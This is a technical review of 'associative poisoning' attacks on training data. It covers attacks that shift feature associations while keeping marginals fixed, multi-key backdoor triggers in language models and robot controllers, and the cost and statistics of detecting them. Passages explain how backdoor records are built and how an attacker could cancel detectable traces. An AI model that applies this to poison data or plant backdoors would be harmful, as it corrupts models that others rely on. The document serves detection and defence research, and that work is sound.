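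The same step extends the pattern to any larger number of features. Applying the three-feature pattern where a fourth feature is absent, and its opposite where that feature is present, changes only the four-way table. *Adversarial Estimation of Binary Configuration Probabilities under Sparse Dependence* (2024) gives an example with four features coded as +1 and −1, where each combination has probability (1 + γz₁z₂z₃z₄)/16. The four-way correlation is γ, and all pairwise and three-way correlations are zero.

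Hidden changes are harder to describe when features have more than two categories. The small exchanges of Diaconis and Sturmfels are enough for any two features. For three features with three categories each, *An introduction to computational algebraic statistics* (2016) reports that the corresponding moves, which preserve all the two-way tables, are not enough on their own, because some hidden changes require larger rearrangements.

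### The multi-feature procedure of Mohus and colleagues

Mohus and colleagues also extend associative poisoning to three or more features. For each pair of features in turn, their procedure divides the records into strata that agree on all the other features and applies the pairwise change within each stratum. This extension does not produce a hidden third-order change.

Within a stratum, the other features are constant, so the step preserves every marginal and every pairwise table except that of the chosen pair. But because the procedure uses a positive ε in every stratum, the changes add up to τ = Σε_z, and the joint table of the chosen pair moves by (+τ, −τ, −τ, +τ). This is ordinary associative poisoning, and a pairwise check can detect it. To avoid detection by that check, the attacker would need positive and negative changes that cancel, making τ zero, as in the patient example. Mohus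 and colleagues say that attacks at higher levels are harder to detect, but by their own definitions this procedure stays at level 2.

The procedure also doesn't always strengthen every pair, although they say it does. If the eight combinations of X, Y and Z are equally common and the attacker first applies the largest possible change to X and Y, those two features then agree in every record. In each stratum of the other two pairs, one of the cells that the next step would draw from is now empty, so the procedure stops with Z still independent of both X and Y. If the attacker instead takes small equal steps and rotates among the pairs, the data approach a state in which half of the records have all three features and half have none. Every pairwise MCC is then close to 1, which any pairwise check with a clean reference would detect.

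Mohus and colleagues add a step they call XOR encoding, which reverses the definition of some features before the procedure runs so that chosen pairs become negatively associated. Despite its name, the step has little to do with the parity pattern. They say it can target arbitrary sets of associations, but it cannot make all three pairs among three features negative. Reversing one feature changes the direction of two pairs, so the number of negative pairs is always zero or two.

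They did not test the procedure on image generators. Their implementation replaces a photograph with one from the test set that has the required features, and they expected the groups of matching photographs to become too small as the number of features grows. The CelebA test set contains roughly 40,000 photographs. Ten features divide them into 1,024 groups of about 40 on average, and many real groups would be smaller or empty. But three features make eight groups averaging about 5,000 photographs, so group size is a weak reason not to test three features. Their experiments do not show whether a generator would reproduce a change that exists only at order 3, which depends on how well models learn high-order structure.

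### Triggers that need two keys

Some backdoors produce a harmful output only when two or more trigger features, or keys, occur together. *LoRAScan* (2026), which deals with backdoors in language models, notes that incomplete combinations then appear benign. This is true when testing the finished model one key at a time, but counting features in the training data can still reveal each key separately, because the rule is an AND and not an XOR.

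Suppose the four combinations of keys A and B are equally common, and the output occurs exactly when both keys are present. Key A then occurs in half of the records, the output in a quarter, and key A and the output together in a quarter. Their covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and dividing by √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75) gives an MCC of 0.58. If the output instead occurred when exactly one key was present (XOR), the MCC would be 0.

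Other proportions change the size of this trace but cannot remove it. If the output never occurs without key A, its frequency among records with A is its overall frequency divided by the frequency of A, which is higher than the overall frequency unless every record has A. Adding keys weakens the trace. With n keys and all combinations equally common, each key's MCC with the output is 1/√(2ⁿ − 1), or 0.38 for three keys and 0.03 for ten.

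Published attacks leave traces of similar size. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to give a chosen output only when one key appeared in the instruction and another in the accompanying text or image. In one test, the attack succeeded every time when both keys were present, and at most 2.06% of the time otherwise. The attacker supplies a trained model, so the victim has no data to count, but the same records would be visible in a shared dataset. For tasks with images, the default settings add three sets of records to the clean data, each a tenth of its size. One set has both keys and the chosen output, and the other two each have a single key and normal outputs. If the keys and the chosen output occur nowhere else, each key has an MCC of 0.68 with that output.

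The trace also depends on how the defender defines the feature. For text tasks, Huang and colleagues used seven sets of benign records, in which a key was missing or in the wrong place. Under the same assumptions, the MCC between the first key and the output is 0.34 if the feature is "the word appears anywhere" and 0.54 if it is "the word appears in the instruction". The keys were common words, so their natural occurrences would lower both figures.

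In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) combined a particular opening token with a minimum text length. They used 3,000 clean records, 300 with each key alone and 300 with both. These are the same proportions as in the image tasks of Huang and colleagues, so if the output occurs only with both keys, the token again has an MCC of 0.68. If the output is an ordinary label that a quarter of the benign records also carry, the MCC is 0.29. After training on these data, the model learned this pairwise association and responded to the token even in texts that were too short. Wen and colleagues corrected this by giving more weight to benign records near the length threshold.

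*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor for robot controllers that needs three conditions at once: a starting pose, an image pattern and a phrase in the instruction. A tenth of the training episodes teach the failure, and another tenth pair the same pose and image pattern with a different phrase and normal behaviour. If each frame counts as a record and all episodes are equally long, the pose has an MCC of about 0.59 with the failing action. The MCC would be about 0.92 if clean episodes replaced the ones with the different phrase. The different-phrase episodes make the backdoor more selective and also weaken this pairwise correlation, but much of it remains.

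Existing checks could find a single key. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) scores each word by how much a label's share among texts containing that word differs from its expected share. In the weaker version of the example from Wen and colleagues, 62.5% of the texts containing the token have the target label, compared with 31% of all texts. With 600 texts containing the token, the difference is about 17 standard errors.

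An attacker could cancel this trace only if the output also occurs for ordinary reasons. The attacker would then have to make the output rarer among records with only one key, by just enough to offset its excess among records with both. By the dimension count, the total change among the two keys and the output would have to be a multiple of the parity pattern, and finding it requires a test of all three features together. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma, 2013) develops such a test, which is sensitive to cases where two independent causes influence a third variable weakly on their own but strongly in combination.

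## Checks of each order and what they cost

Every change to a joint distribution appears at some order, so a defender who kept checking larger groups of features would eventually find it. Mohus and colleagues' third premise is that checking even pairs is too demanding. A check takes computing time and memory, raises false alarms, and needs enough records to tell a real change from chance. These burdens grow at very different rates as the groups get larger, and which one matters most depends on the dataset.

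### The levels

Mohus and colleagues propose a detector they call "dumb", which is given certain statistics of the clean training set and compares them with the same statistics of the suspect copy. For N records and M features, they give the following complexities, omitting constant factors.

| Level | What the detector compares | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of records | N | 1 |
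| 1 | The marginal of each feature | NM | M |
| 2 | The joint table of each pair | NM² | M² |

They stop at pairs, but the same reasoning gives the time and memory needed at any order. M features form roughly Mᵏ/k! groups of k, so a check of order k takes time proportional to NMᵏ and memory proportional to Mᵏ. The detector needs to store only one number per group if it also keeps the numbers for the lower orders. For the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, it stores 821 numbers up to order 2: the record count, 40 marginals and 780 pair shares.

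The formula Mohus and colleagues give for Level 2, M², is polynomial in the number of features. This contradicts their claim that time and memory at higher levels "grow exponentially with the number of features", which they say makes such a detector infeasible in the real world. Doubling the number of features from 40 to 80 raises the number of pairs about fourfold, from 780 to 3,160, whereas 2ᴹ would rise from about 10¹² to about 10²⁴.

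The cost does grow exponentially when the order itself rises, as this count of groups shows.

| Order | Groups with 40 features | Groups with 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 9,880 | 166,167,000 |
| 4 | 91,390 | 41 billion |
| All orders together | 1.1 trillion | about 10³⁰¹ |

Perhaps "the number of features" refers to the number that the detector considers jointly. The statement would then be true, but it would not be a reason to avoid checking pairs, because that number is always two for pairs.

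### Time and memory

CelebA's training set has 121,599 records, so NM² is about 195 million elementary operations, or half that if the detector counts each pair only once. A processor that performs a billion simple operations per second finishes in a fraction of a second. Storing each attribute as a string of bits, one per photograph, makes the count faster. One instruction then combines the bits for 64 photographs and another counts the ones, so each pair takes 1,900 steps and all 780 pairs take about 1.5 million. Counting the pairs takes far less time than training a model, which took Mohus and colleagues four to eight days on a graphics processor for each of their image generators.

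For a larger table, with 1,000 features and as many records as CelebA, the same method processes all 166 million triples in about five minutes on one processor core, and the counts take up about 665 megabytes. At order 4 the counts would need more than 160 gigabytes, and the check becomes impractical at slightly higher orders.

Even pairs take a lot of memory and time to count when there are very many features. If every word in a vocabulary of a million is a feature, there are 500 billion pairs, whose counts fill two terabytes. Checking every pair for a million texts would take one core about 90 days. But most words are absent from most texts, so the detector can count only the pairs that occur together in each text. A text with 200 different words contains 19,900 pairs, so a million such texts require about 20 billion additions, however large the vocabulary is.

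A larger dataset need not require more computation either, because a random sample of the records is often enough. By the error calculation below, a sample of about 20,000 records is enough to detect a shift of 0.05 in the MCC of one pair among 499,500, 95% of the time. This holds whether the full dataset has a million records or a billion.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Mohus and colleagues treat pairwise statistics as easy to obtain. When they explain how they measure association, they count (2d)² joint probabilities for d binary features and note that all of them can be calculated exactly. Their proposed defence begins by computing the mutual information of every labelled pair. However, the count of pairs leaves out the work of extracting unlabelled features.

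The paper's second premise, that defenders check only marginals, depends on the same calculation, since the reason given is that joint probabilities would require "exponentially more resources". That reason fails for a table with 40 or 1,000 columns. Many defenders may still check only marginals, out of habit or because nobody kept the clean pair counts, but the paper offers no evidence of this beyond the supposed resource requirement.

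### False alarms

The "dumb" detector has the exact statistics of the dataset from before the attacker altered it, so there is no sampling error. An unaltered copy matches every count, while exchanging values between just two records changes the count of the target pair by one. The detector therefore raises no false alarms and can detect even a single exchange.

Poisoning is harder to detect when the defender's reference describes other records from the same source, because two unpoisoned samples differ by chance. If the reference gives the exact probabilities and the suspect data are a random sample of N records, the sample MCC of two nearly independent features has a standard error of about 1/√N.

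A common rule flags any result more than 1.96 standard errors from the expected value, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Applied to every pair of 40 features, this rule flags about 39 pairs in clean data. With 1,000 features, it flags about 25,000 pairs and 8.3 million triples. The Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole check at 5% or less. This makes each test's threshold stricter, so a shift has to be larger for the detector to flag it.

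| Features | Order | Tests | Threshold in standard errors | Smallest visible shift, N = 1,000 | Smallest visible shift, N = 121,599 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 780 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.0115 |
| 40 | 3 | 9,880 | 4.6 | 0.14 | 0.0131 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 499,500 | 5.3 | 0.17 | 0.0153 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 166,167,000 | 6.3 | 0.20 | 0.0181 |

For triples, the shift is in the three-way correlation, which has the same standard error when the features are independent.

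The threshold rises slowly because large chance deviations are rare. Between the first and last rows, the number of tests grows by a factor of 213,000, but the threshold grows by less than 60%, and detecting a shift of a given size takes about two and a half times as many records. A defender who can name in advance the 20 pairs that matter most, such as a drug and its known side effects, needs a threshold of only 3.0.

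These thresholds assume that chance deviations follow the normal distribution, but this fails for rare combinations. In a million records with 1,000 independent features, each present in 1% of records, any given triple should occur about once, with a standard error of about one. The threshold of 6.3 standard errors would therefore flag a triple that occurs eight times. Chance alone makes about one triple in 100,000 occur at least that often, which would produce about 1,700 false alarms among the 166 million triples. An exact calculation using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, raises the threshold to 13 occurrences, still far below the 100 in the earlier example of an attack on three rare features.

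Very large datasets have the opposite problem, because tests on them flag even small differences between honest datasets. With 100 million records, the threshold for 499,500 pairs is a shift of about 0.0005. Honest data from another year or country will often differ from the reference by more than that. Correcting for multiple tests won't remove these differences, because they are real. The defender has to decide how large a shift is worth investigating, which requires knowing how much clean data vary from one collection to the next.

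### How small an attack the records can show

The thresholds determine which versions of the CelebA attack a pairwise check would catch. At N = 121,599, one standard error is about 0.003. The full attack on "high cheekbones" and "male" moves the MCC from −0.24 to 0.94, or about 400 standard errors. An attacker who controls a random 10% of the photographs can move it by 0.12, or about 40 standard errors. An attacker who controls 1% can move it by at most 0.012, which is almost exactly the threshold.

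A shift at the threshold goes undetected half the time, because chance is as likely to push the measured value down as up. A shift must be about 1.6 standard errors larger to be caught 95% of the time. For the 780 pairs, that is a shift of 0.016 with CelebA's records and 0.18 with 1,000 records. A defender with exact clean probabilities would reliably catch an attacker who controls 1.4% of CelebA, or about 1,700 photographs, and uses their full potential, but would usually miss one who controls 0.5%.

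Small datasets offer much less protection. In a table of 1,000 patients with 40 columns, counting every pair takes almost no time, but the threshold for a shift in the MCC is 0.13. If two columns had the same frequencies and association as the CelebA pair, an attacker who controlled a tenth of the records could shift the MCC by 0.12 and would escape detection more often than not. The attack would get through because the hospital has too few records, not because checking every pair takes too much computation.

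The reference has sampling error too. If it consists of n trusted records, the standard error grows to √(1/N + 1/n). With 1,000 trusted records, the threshold for 780 pairs cannot fall below about 0.13, no matter how many records the suspect dataset has.

### One strong change or many faint ones

Associative poisoning puts its whole effect into one pair of features, which is the easiest case for a detector that checks every pair. An attacker could instead shift many associations slightly, so that none would pass the threshold but together they might amount to a considerable change.

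O'Donnell and Zhao study how many records it takes to detect changes of either kind. In their problem, the clean data are k-wise uniform, meaning that any k features behave like independent fair coin flips. The poisoned data come from a distribution at least δ away from every k-wise uniform distribution, where distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives how many records are enough to tell the two cases apart, leaving out constants that depend on k. The last column also omits logarithmic factors at order 2 and above.

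| Order | Clean data known only to be k-wise uniform | All clean features independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log M / δ² | log M / δ² |
| 2 | M² / δ² | M / δ² |
| k | Mᵏ / δ² | M^(k/2) / δ² |

The number of records needed to check marginals grows only with log M, where M is the number of features. For pairs, it grows at least in proportion to M, since O'Donnell and Zhao prove that any test needs at least about M/δ² records. With 1,000 features, log M is only about 7, so checking pairs takes far more records.

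Small deviations add up at order 2 but not at order 1. Each feature is coded here as +1 or −1, so that its average is zero in clean data. O'Donnell and Zhao show that if every average is within ε of zero, the data are within a distance ε of a distribution with the correct marginals, regardless of the number of features, M. If every average and every pairwise correlation is within ε of zero, the distance to a pairwise uniform distribution can be as large as a constant times Mε. At order k the upper bound on the distance grows as M^(k/2)ε, and they prove that this power of M cannot be reduced when k is even.

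Suppose 1,000 features are fair coin flips, and an attacker gives each of the 499,500 pairs a correlation of magnitude 0.001, positive for some pairs and negative for others. The squares of these correlations sum to about 0.5.

A defender who tests the pairs one at a time needs about 28 million records before a correlation of 0.001 reaches the threshold of 5.3 standard errors. Adding up the squares of all the measured correlations requires far fewer records. In clean data with N records, chance makes this sum vary by about 1,000/N around its expected value, or 0.14 with 7,000 records. The attack adds 0.5, about three and a half times that variation, which makes it easy to detect. If the attacker had put the same total into a single pair, its correlation would be 0.71 and would reach the threshold with about 60 records.

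The best test depends on how the attacker distributed the change. A test of the largest deviation detects a concentrated attack from very few records, and a test of the sum of squared deviations detects a diffuse one. A defender can run both and split the permitted false-alarm rate between them, which barely raises either threshold. The sum shows that something has changed, but not which pairs of features changed.

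The signs of the correlations also matter. If all the correlations in the example were positive, the variance in the number of features per record would double, and a defender could see this without checking any pair of features. O'Donnell and Zhao rule out this shortcut in their proof by reversing the coding of randomly chosen features, so that nobody knows which correlations should be positive.

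Their own test also uses a sum of squares, but it compares records two at a time instead of listing the groups of features. For fair coins, the contribution of all groups of k features to the sum depends only on how many features the two records have in common, counting shared absences. The test therefore needs about N²/2 comparisons at any order, or 24.5 million for 7,000 records. The required number of records still grows with the order. For 1,000 features, M^(k/2) is 1,000 for pairs, about 32,000 for triples and a million for groups of four.

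These bounds apply only roughly to real data, where features have unequal frequencies and genuine associations. The defender would have to subtract the clean correlations before squaring. A diffuse change is of little use to an attacker who wants a generator to link two particular attributes, but it would suit one who wants to correlate a single feature, such as a patient's sex, weakly with hundreds of others.

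At high orders, computing time may be a barrier even when there are enough records. The evidence comes from the planted clique problem, which asks whether someone has taken a random network and connected every pair of points in a small group. Researchers believe that no algorithm can detect this in polynomial time if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points. Mardia (2021) explains in *Logspace Reducibility From Secret Leakage Planted Clique* that earlier work showed a fast test for approximate k-wise independence would also solve this problem, so such a test probably doesn't exist. Mardia proves a similar connection for algorithms with very little memory. But a defender can list all groups of a fixed size, such as pairs or triples, in polynomial time, so the barrier can apply only when the order grows with the number of features.

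### Finding a pair without checking every pair

For millions of features, even M² steps are a lot, so computer scientists have looked for faster ways to find a strongly correlated pair. They usually study the light bulb problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1988. Many bulbs blink on and off at random, all independently except for one correlated pair, and the task is to find that pair. In a dataset, each bulb is a feature and each moment of observation is a record.

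The problem requires few records. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018) explains that the correlated pair is very likely to be the most similar pair once the number of records exceeds a constant times log M, where M is the number of features. With far fewer records, some pair of unrelated features would match perfectly by chance. For a million features and a correlation of 0.5, the Bonferroni calculation gives about 220 records.

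The simplest method compares every pair of features. Locality-sensitive hashing sorts features into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together, then compares only features in the same bucket. *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (Alman and Zhang, 2023) gives its running time as M^(2/(1+ρ)) for a correlation of ρ. This is fast for strong correlations but approaches M² as the correlation weakens.

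In 2012, Gregory Valiant found a method whose exponent stays below 2 for any fixed correlation, however weak. It first combines real records into many artificial ones, to compensate for noise in the sums that follow. It then groups the features and adds up each group. Multiplying the table of these sums by itself gives one number for every pair of groups, and the number stands out for the pair that contains the correlated features. The method then compares only the members of those two groups one by one.

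The method's speed depends on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is the smallest power for which two M × M matrices can be multiplied in about M^ω steps. Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen later reduced the method's running time to M^(2ω/3) steps, which Alman and Zhang put at M^1.582 using the value of ω known in 2023.

That value has since fallen. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave a constructive proof with an explicit algorithm. Inserting 9/4 into 2ω/3 lowers the exponent of the light bulb problem to 1.5. In November, OpenAI released a preprint whose main theorem puts ω at exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If that theorem holds, this method cannot get below 1.5. Alman and Zhang had calculated that it would reach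 4/3 if ω were 2, as many researchers expected. Other methods might still do better, since the only known lower limit is the time needed to read the data.

The table shows what the exponents would mean for a million features if constant factors didn't matter.

| Method | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every pair | 2 | 10¹² |
| Hashing, for a correlation of 0.1 | 1.818 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Small building blocks (Alman and Zhang) | 1.797 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
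| Matrix multiplication, as of 2023 | 1.582 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Matrix multiplication with ω = 9/4 | 1.5 | 10⁹ |

Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are so large that it would be worth using only on inputs far larger than any real dataset. Practical programs build on small blocks, such as Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. For the light bulb problem, this gives an exponent of 1.872. Alman and Zhang reduce it to 1.797 with a block that needs only five multiplications. The block leaves out some terms of the correct product and adds some wrong ones, but a strong correlation can still be detected despite the errors.

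Faster searches can also require many more records. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) guarantees success if there are at least 5ρ^(−4ω/(9ε) − 2/3) log M records, where a smaller ε makes the search faster. With ω = 9/4 and ε = 0.25, the exponent of ρ is about −4.7, so the guarantee requires more than three million records for a correlation of 0.1 among a million features. Comparing every pair would find the same correlation with about 5,500 records at the Bonferroni threshold. The guarantee may well be pessimistic, but it suggests that a defender who has limited records and is looking for a weak correlation will often do better to check every pair.

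Sketches reduce the memory instead, by assigning the pairs at random to a much smaller number of counters and adding each pair's correlation to its counter with a random sign. The many small correlations largely cancel, while a large one remains visible in its counter. Repeating this with different random assignments identifies the pair. *Engineering Compressed Matrix Multiplication with the Fast Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (2026) develops a fast version of this. Its tests include a single correlation of about 0.8 hidden among values close to zero, and the light bulb problem, which it describes as perhaps the hardest.

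All these methods look for a strong correlation among weak ones, but real data contain many strong correlations that nobody planted. A defender who has as many clean records as suspect ones can remove these from the search. For each feature, the defender lists its values in the suspect records as +1s and −1s, then appends its values in the clean records. A second set of lists is identical except that the clean values have the opposite sign. Multiplying feature i's list from the first set by feature j's list from the second, entry by entry, and summing gives the association of i and j in the suspect data minus their association in the clean data. Genuine associations cancel, apart from sampling error, and a search for outliers between the two sets finds the pairs whose association has changed. If the marginals also match, a changed sum means a changed MCC.

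## An experiment on image generators

Associative poisoning is meant to change a model's output as well as its training data, so Mohus and colleagues trained image generators on clean and poisoned data and compared the resulting pictures. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or follow-up, so the evidence comes from this one set of experiments.

### The design

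The experiments used images from CelebA and Recipe1M, a collection of recipes with food photographs, all reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. In CelebA, the attacks linked "mouth slightly open" with "wearing lipstick" and "high cheekbones" with "male". In Recipe1M, they linked olive oil with eggs and vanilla extract with baking soda. Every attack on these yes-or-no features was positive, meaning it was designed to make the two features occur together more often.

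Mohus and colleagues trained two kinds of generator. Diffusion-GAN has one network that produces pictures and another trained to distinguish them from real ones. DDPM-IP is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Two training runs on the same data can give different results, so the team trained ten models with different random seeds for each configuration, clean or poisoned. DDPM-IP did not train stably on Recipe1M, which left six combinations of feature pair and generator.

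Classifiers then labelled the generated pictures, since there were too many to label by hand. Mohus and colleagues report each classifier's area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random picture with the feature above a random picture without it. The areas range from 0.92 to 0.99 for the four CelebA features, but are only 0.81 for olive oil and 0.86 for eggs. These lower areas are unsurprising, because a photograph of a finished dish often doesn't show whether it contains olive oil.

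They compared clean and poisoned models with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the values from all 20 models and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would explain. They count an attack as successful if the association changes significantly in the intended direction and the stealth measures do not differ significantly. These measures are how often each feature appears in the generated pictures and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for image generators.

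### Changes in the generated pictures

The association moved in the intended direction in all six combinations, and every change was significant at the 5% level. The table gives averages over the models.

| Feature pair | Generator | MCC, clean | MCC, poisoned | MI, clean | MI, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.093 |
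| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.031 |

The association between olive oil and eggs changed least. Its MI fell, as expected when an attack weakens a negative association, but about four fifths of the original MCC remained. Mohus and colleagues cite this case as evidence that the attack can "erase" dependencies, but that word is too strong for a reduction of about one fifth. The attack on high cheekbones and male is better evidence because it reversed the association in both generators.

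Both generators also weakened associations that nobody had tampered with. High cheekbones and male have an MCC of −0.24 in the clean photographs, but only −0.135 in pictures from clean Diffusion-GAN models and −0.063 in pictures from clean DDPM-IP models. If the poisoned training set had the maximum MCC of 0.94, Diffusion-GAN reproduced roughly half of both the genuine and the planted association, and DDPM-IP about a fifth. In that case, the models would reproduce a planted association nearly as well as a genuine one.

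Mohus and colleagues suggest that the weakening occurs because generators only approximate their training distribution and classifiers make mistakes. Classifier mistakes can have a large effect. If two features each occur in half of the pictures and a classifier mislabels a random 10% of them for each feature, the measured MCC is only 64% of the true one, so a true value of 0.75 would appear as 0.48. The attack may therefore have changed the pictures more than the table shows.

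A separate test varied the attacker's share of the training data from 0 to 30% in steps of five percentage points. It used Diffusion-GAN with the mouth and lipstick pair, and compared models after 5 million training images instead of the usual 12 million. The association rose significantly at every share from 10% upward, but not at 5%, where the one-sided p-value was 0.081. A test with more models would probably detect an effect at 5% too, because the possible change in the training data is proportional to the attacker's share. But with a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons, only the results from 20% upward would remain significant.

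The attack's effect is much less clear in the generators than in the training data. There, an attacker who controls a tenth of CelebA can shift the MCC of high cheekbones and male by about 40 standard errors. A defender with clean pair frequencies could therefore detect an attack far too small to measurably affect ten generators.

### Average colours

The results for numerical features are weaker. Here the attacker tried to raise or lower the correlation between the average amounts of red, green and blue in CelebA pictures. These colours are strongly correlated even without an attack, because a bright picture tends to have more of all three.

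With Diffusion-GAN, only one of six attacks had a significant effect at the 5% level, lowering the correlation of red and green as intended. Mohus and colleagues then tried three of the attacks on DDPM-IP. Two lowered the correlation as intended. The third was meant to raise the correlation of green and blue, but the poisoned models had a significantly lower correlation than the clean ones.

The attack that backfired also shifted the marginals. Average green and average blue were significantly higher in pictures from the poisoned models (p = 0.017 and p < 0.001, respectively). This might come from the inexact colour match of the replacement photographs or from the way DDPM-IP learns. Comparing the two training sets would show which.

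### Where the replacement photographs came from

The maximum attack on high cheekbones and male replaces 58% of the training set with photographs from the test set, which contains only about 40,500. Mohus and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the test set can replace at most 20% of the whole dataset, and less in practice because suitable photographs run out. These limits apply if no photograph is used twice.

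The shortage of suitable photographs matters more than the size of the pool. The attack needs 35,085 photographs of men with high cheekbones, but only 13% of CelebA shows them, so the test set should contain about 5,300. Using each of these once would give an ε of 0.043 and move the MCC of the training data from −0.24 to −0.06. The association would still be negative, whereas the poisoned generators produced MCCs of 0.440 and 0.161.

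Generators that weaken associations are unlikely to have turned −0.06 into 0.44, so the experiment probably used many photographs more than once. At the maximum extent, each man with high cheekbones in the test set would have to appear almost seven times. A defender could detect such copies by hashing every file and counting the hashes that repeat. This requires no clean reference or knowledge of the features, but an attacker could evade it by cropping or re-encoding each copy.

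The pool could supply enough different photographs for a smaller attack. For the feature pair high cheekbones and male, the attacker could control up to about 15% of the training set. The lower steps of the partial-control test are therefore a more realistic guide to what an outsider could do, although the limit may differ for the feature pair in that test.

### The frequency of each feature

For the yes-or-no features, none of the 12 comparisons of marginals between clean and poisoned models was significant. Mohus and colleagues conclude that the attack has negligible effects on how often features appear in generated pictures. The non-significant results do not establish this, because a test can miss a real difference when the data vary too much.

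"Detecting Data Poisoning with Marginal and Joint Feature Statistics" lists the frequency of high cheekbones for each of the 20 Diffusion-GAN models in one comparison. The frequencies range from 0.058 to 0.506, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the difference between the averages of two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.054. If poisoning had shifted the average by ten percentage points, the test would have missed it more often than not.

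Showing that the frequencies are practically equal requires an equivalence test. The researcher first decides what difference is too small to matter, then uses the data to rule out anything larger. With this much variation between models, ruling out a difference of more than two percentage points would require several hundred models per group, each of which takes days to train.

The frequencies in generated pictures are also a poor way to detect poisoning. In the training photographs, 45% have the high cheekbones label, but 18 of the 20 models produced it in less than 34% of their pictures. A defender who compared a model's output with the known frequency would usually see a large difference whether or not the data were poisoned. The replacement procedure is stronger evidence that marginals stay the same, because its arithmetic guarantees this for the two chosen features in the training set.

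### What FID measures

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID to compare generated pictures with real ones. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run every picture through Inception, a neural network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and record 2,048 numbers from a late layer. These are learned features, which have no names.
2. For each set of pictures, compute the mean of every learned feature and the covariance of every pair.
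3. Treat each set as a multivariate normal distribution with those means and covariances, and compute the distance between the two distributions.

If μ₁ and μ₂ are the lists of means and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the tables of covariances, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. The first term measures differences between means, and the second measures differences between variances and covariances. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike. As *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) explains, this is a convenient substitute for the exact distance between the two distributions of images. FID cannot detect a change in the learned features that leaves all their means and covariances the same.

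FID can respond to a change in association even if every marginal stays fixed. With only two learned features, each with a variance of 1, FID would be 0.14 if their correlation rose from 0 to 0.5. Shifting the mean of one feature by half a standard deviation instead would give an FID of 0.25. FID measured against clean pictures could therefore reveal associative poisoning in principle.

Mohus and colleagues instead compared each generator's output with its own training set, so pictures from poisoned models were compared with poisoned photographs. A generator that reproduced the planted association exactly would match those photographs perfectly. The test measures whether poisoning makes the data harder to imitate, but not whether the output differs from clean data. They chose it because a real victim would have only the poisoned dataset.

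Mohus and colleagues describe the FID scores of clean and poisoned models as "nearly identical", but they found significant differences in three of the six combinations, all with Diffusion-GAN. FID was higher after poisoning for both CelebA pairs and lower for the vanilla extract and baking soda pair. The differences may be small, since a test can detect a small shift if it is consistent across models. Still, these three attacks do not meet the researchers' own criterion for stealth, which was no significant difference.

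For some colour attacks, the FID comparisons seem to use fewer than ten models in at least one group. For two attacks, every poisoned model scores below every clean one, and the one-sided p-value is 0.015. With ten models in each group, such complete separation would give a p-value below 0.001. With ten in one group and two in the other, it would give 1/66, or about 0.015.

### Poor FID scores and wrong associations

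Even a comparison with clean pictures might not have revealed the attack, because FID combines many kinds of difference in one number. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) introduces a way to divide the score among directions in the space of learned features. When pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were compared with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a single direction, running from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single object, contributed 24% of the FID. A change in how two attributes occur together could easily go unnoticed beside such a large difference.

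*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that FID can mislead when a dataset differs greatly from ImageNet, as collections of faces like CelebA do. FID has also become less informative for the best generators. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), real ImageNet photographs kept out of the training set have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, while several recent generators score about 1.5 or lower. These generators therefore score better than real photographs, even though their pictures can still be told apart from real ones.

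*Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (Kim, Kwon and Uh, 2023) tests whether image generators preserve pairs of attributes. It uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to score how strongly each picture shows each attribute. It then measures how far generated and training pictures differ in the distribution of each attribute's score, and in the joint distribution for each pair. The results show that a generator can have a good FID and still produce wrong associations between attributes. On a collection of faces, ProjectedGAN had an FID of 5.45, better than the 12.18 of one diffusion model, but its average divergence over pairs was 41.5, against 25.4 for the diffusion model, and it produced babies with beards.

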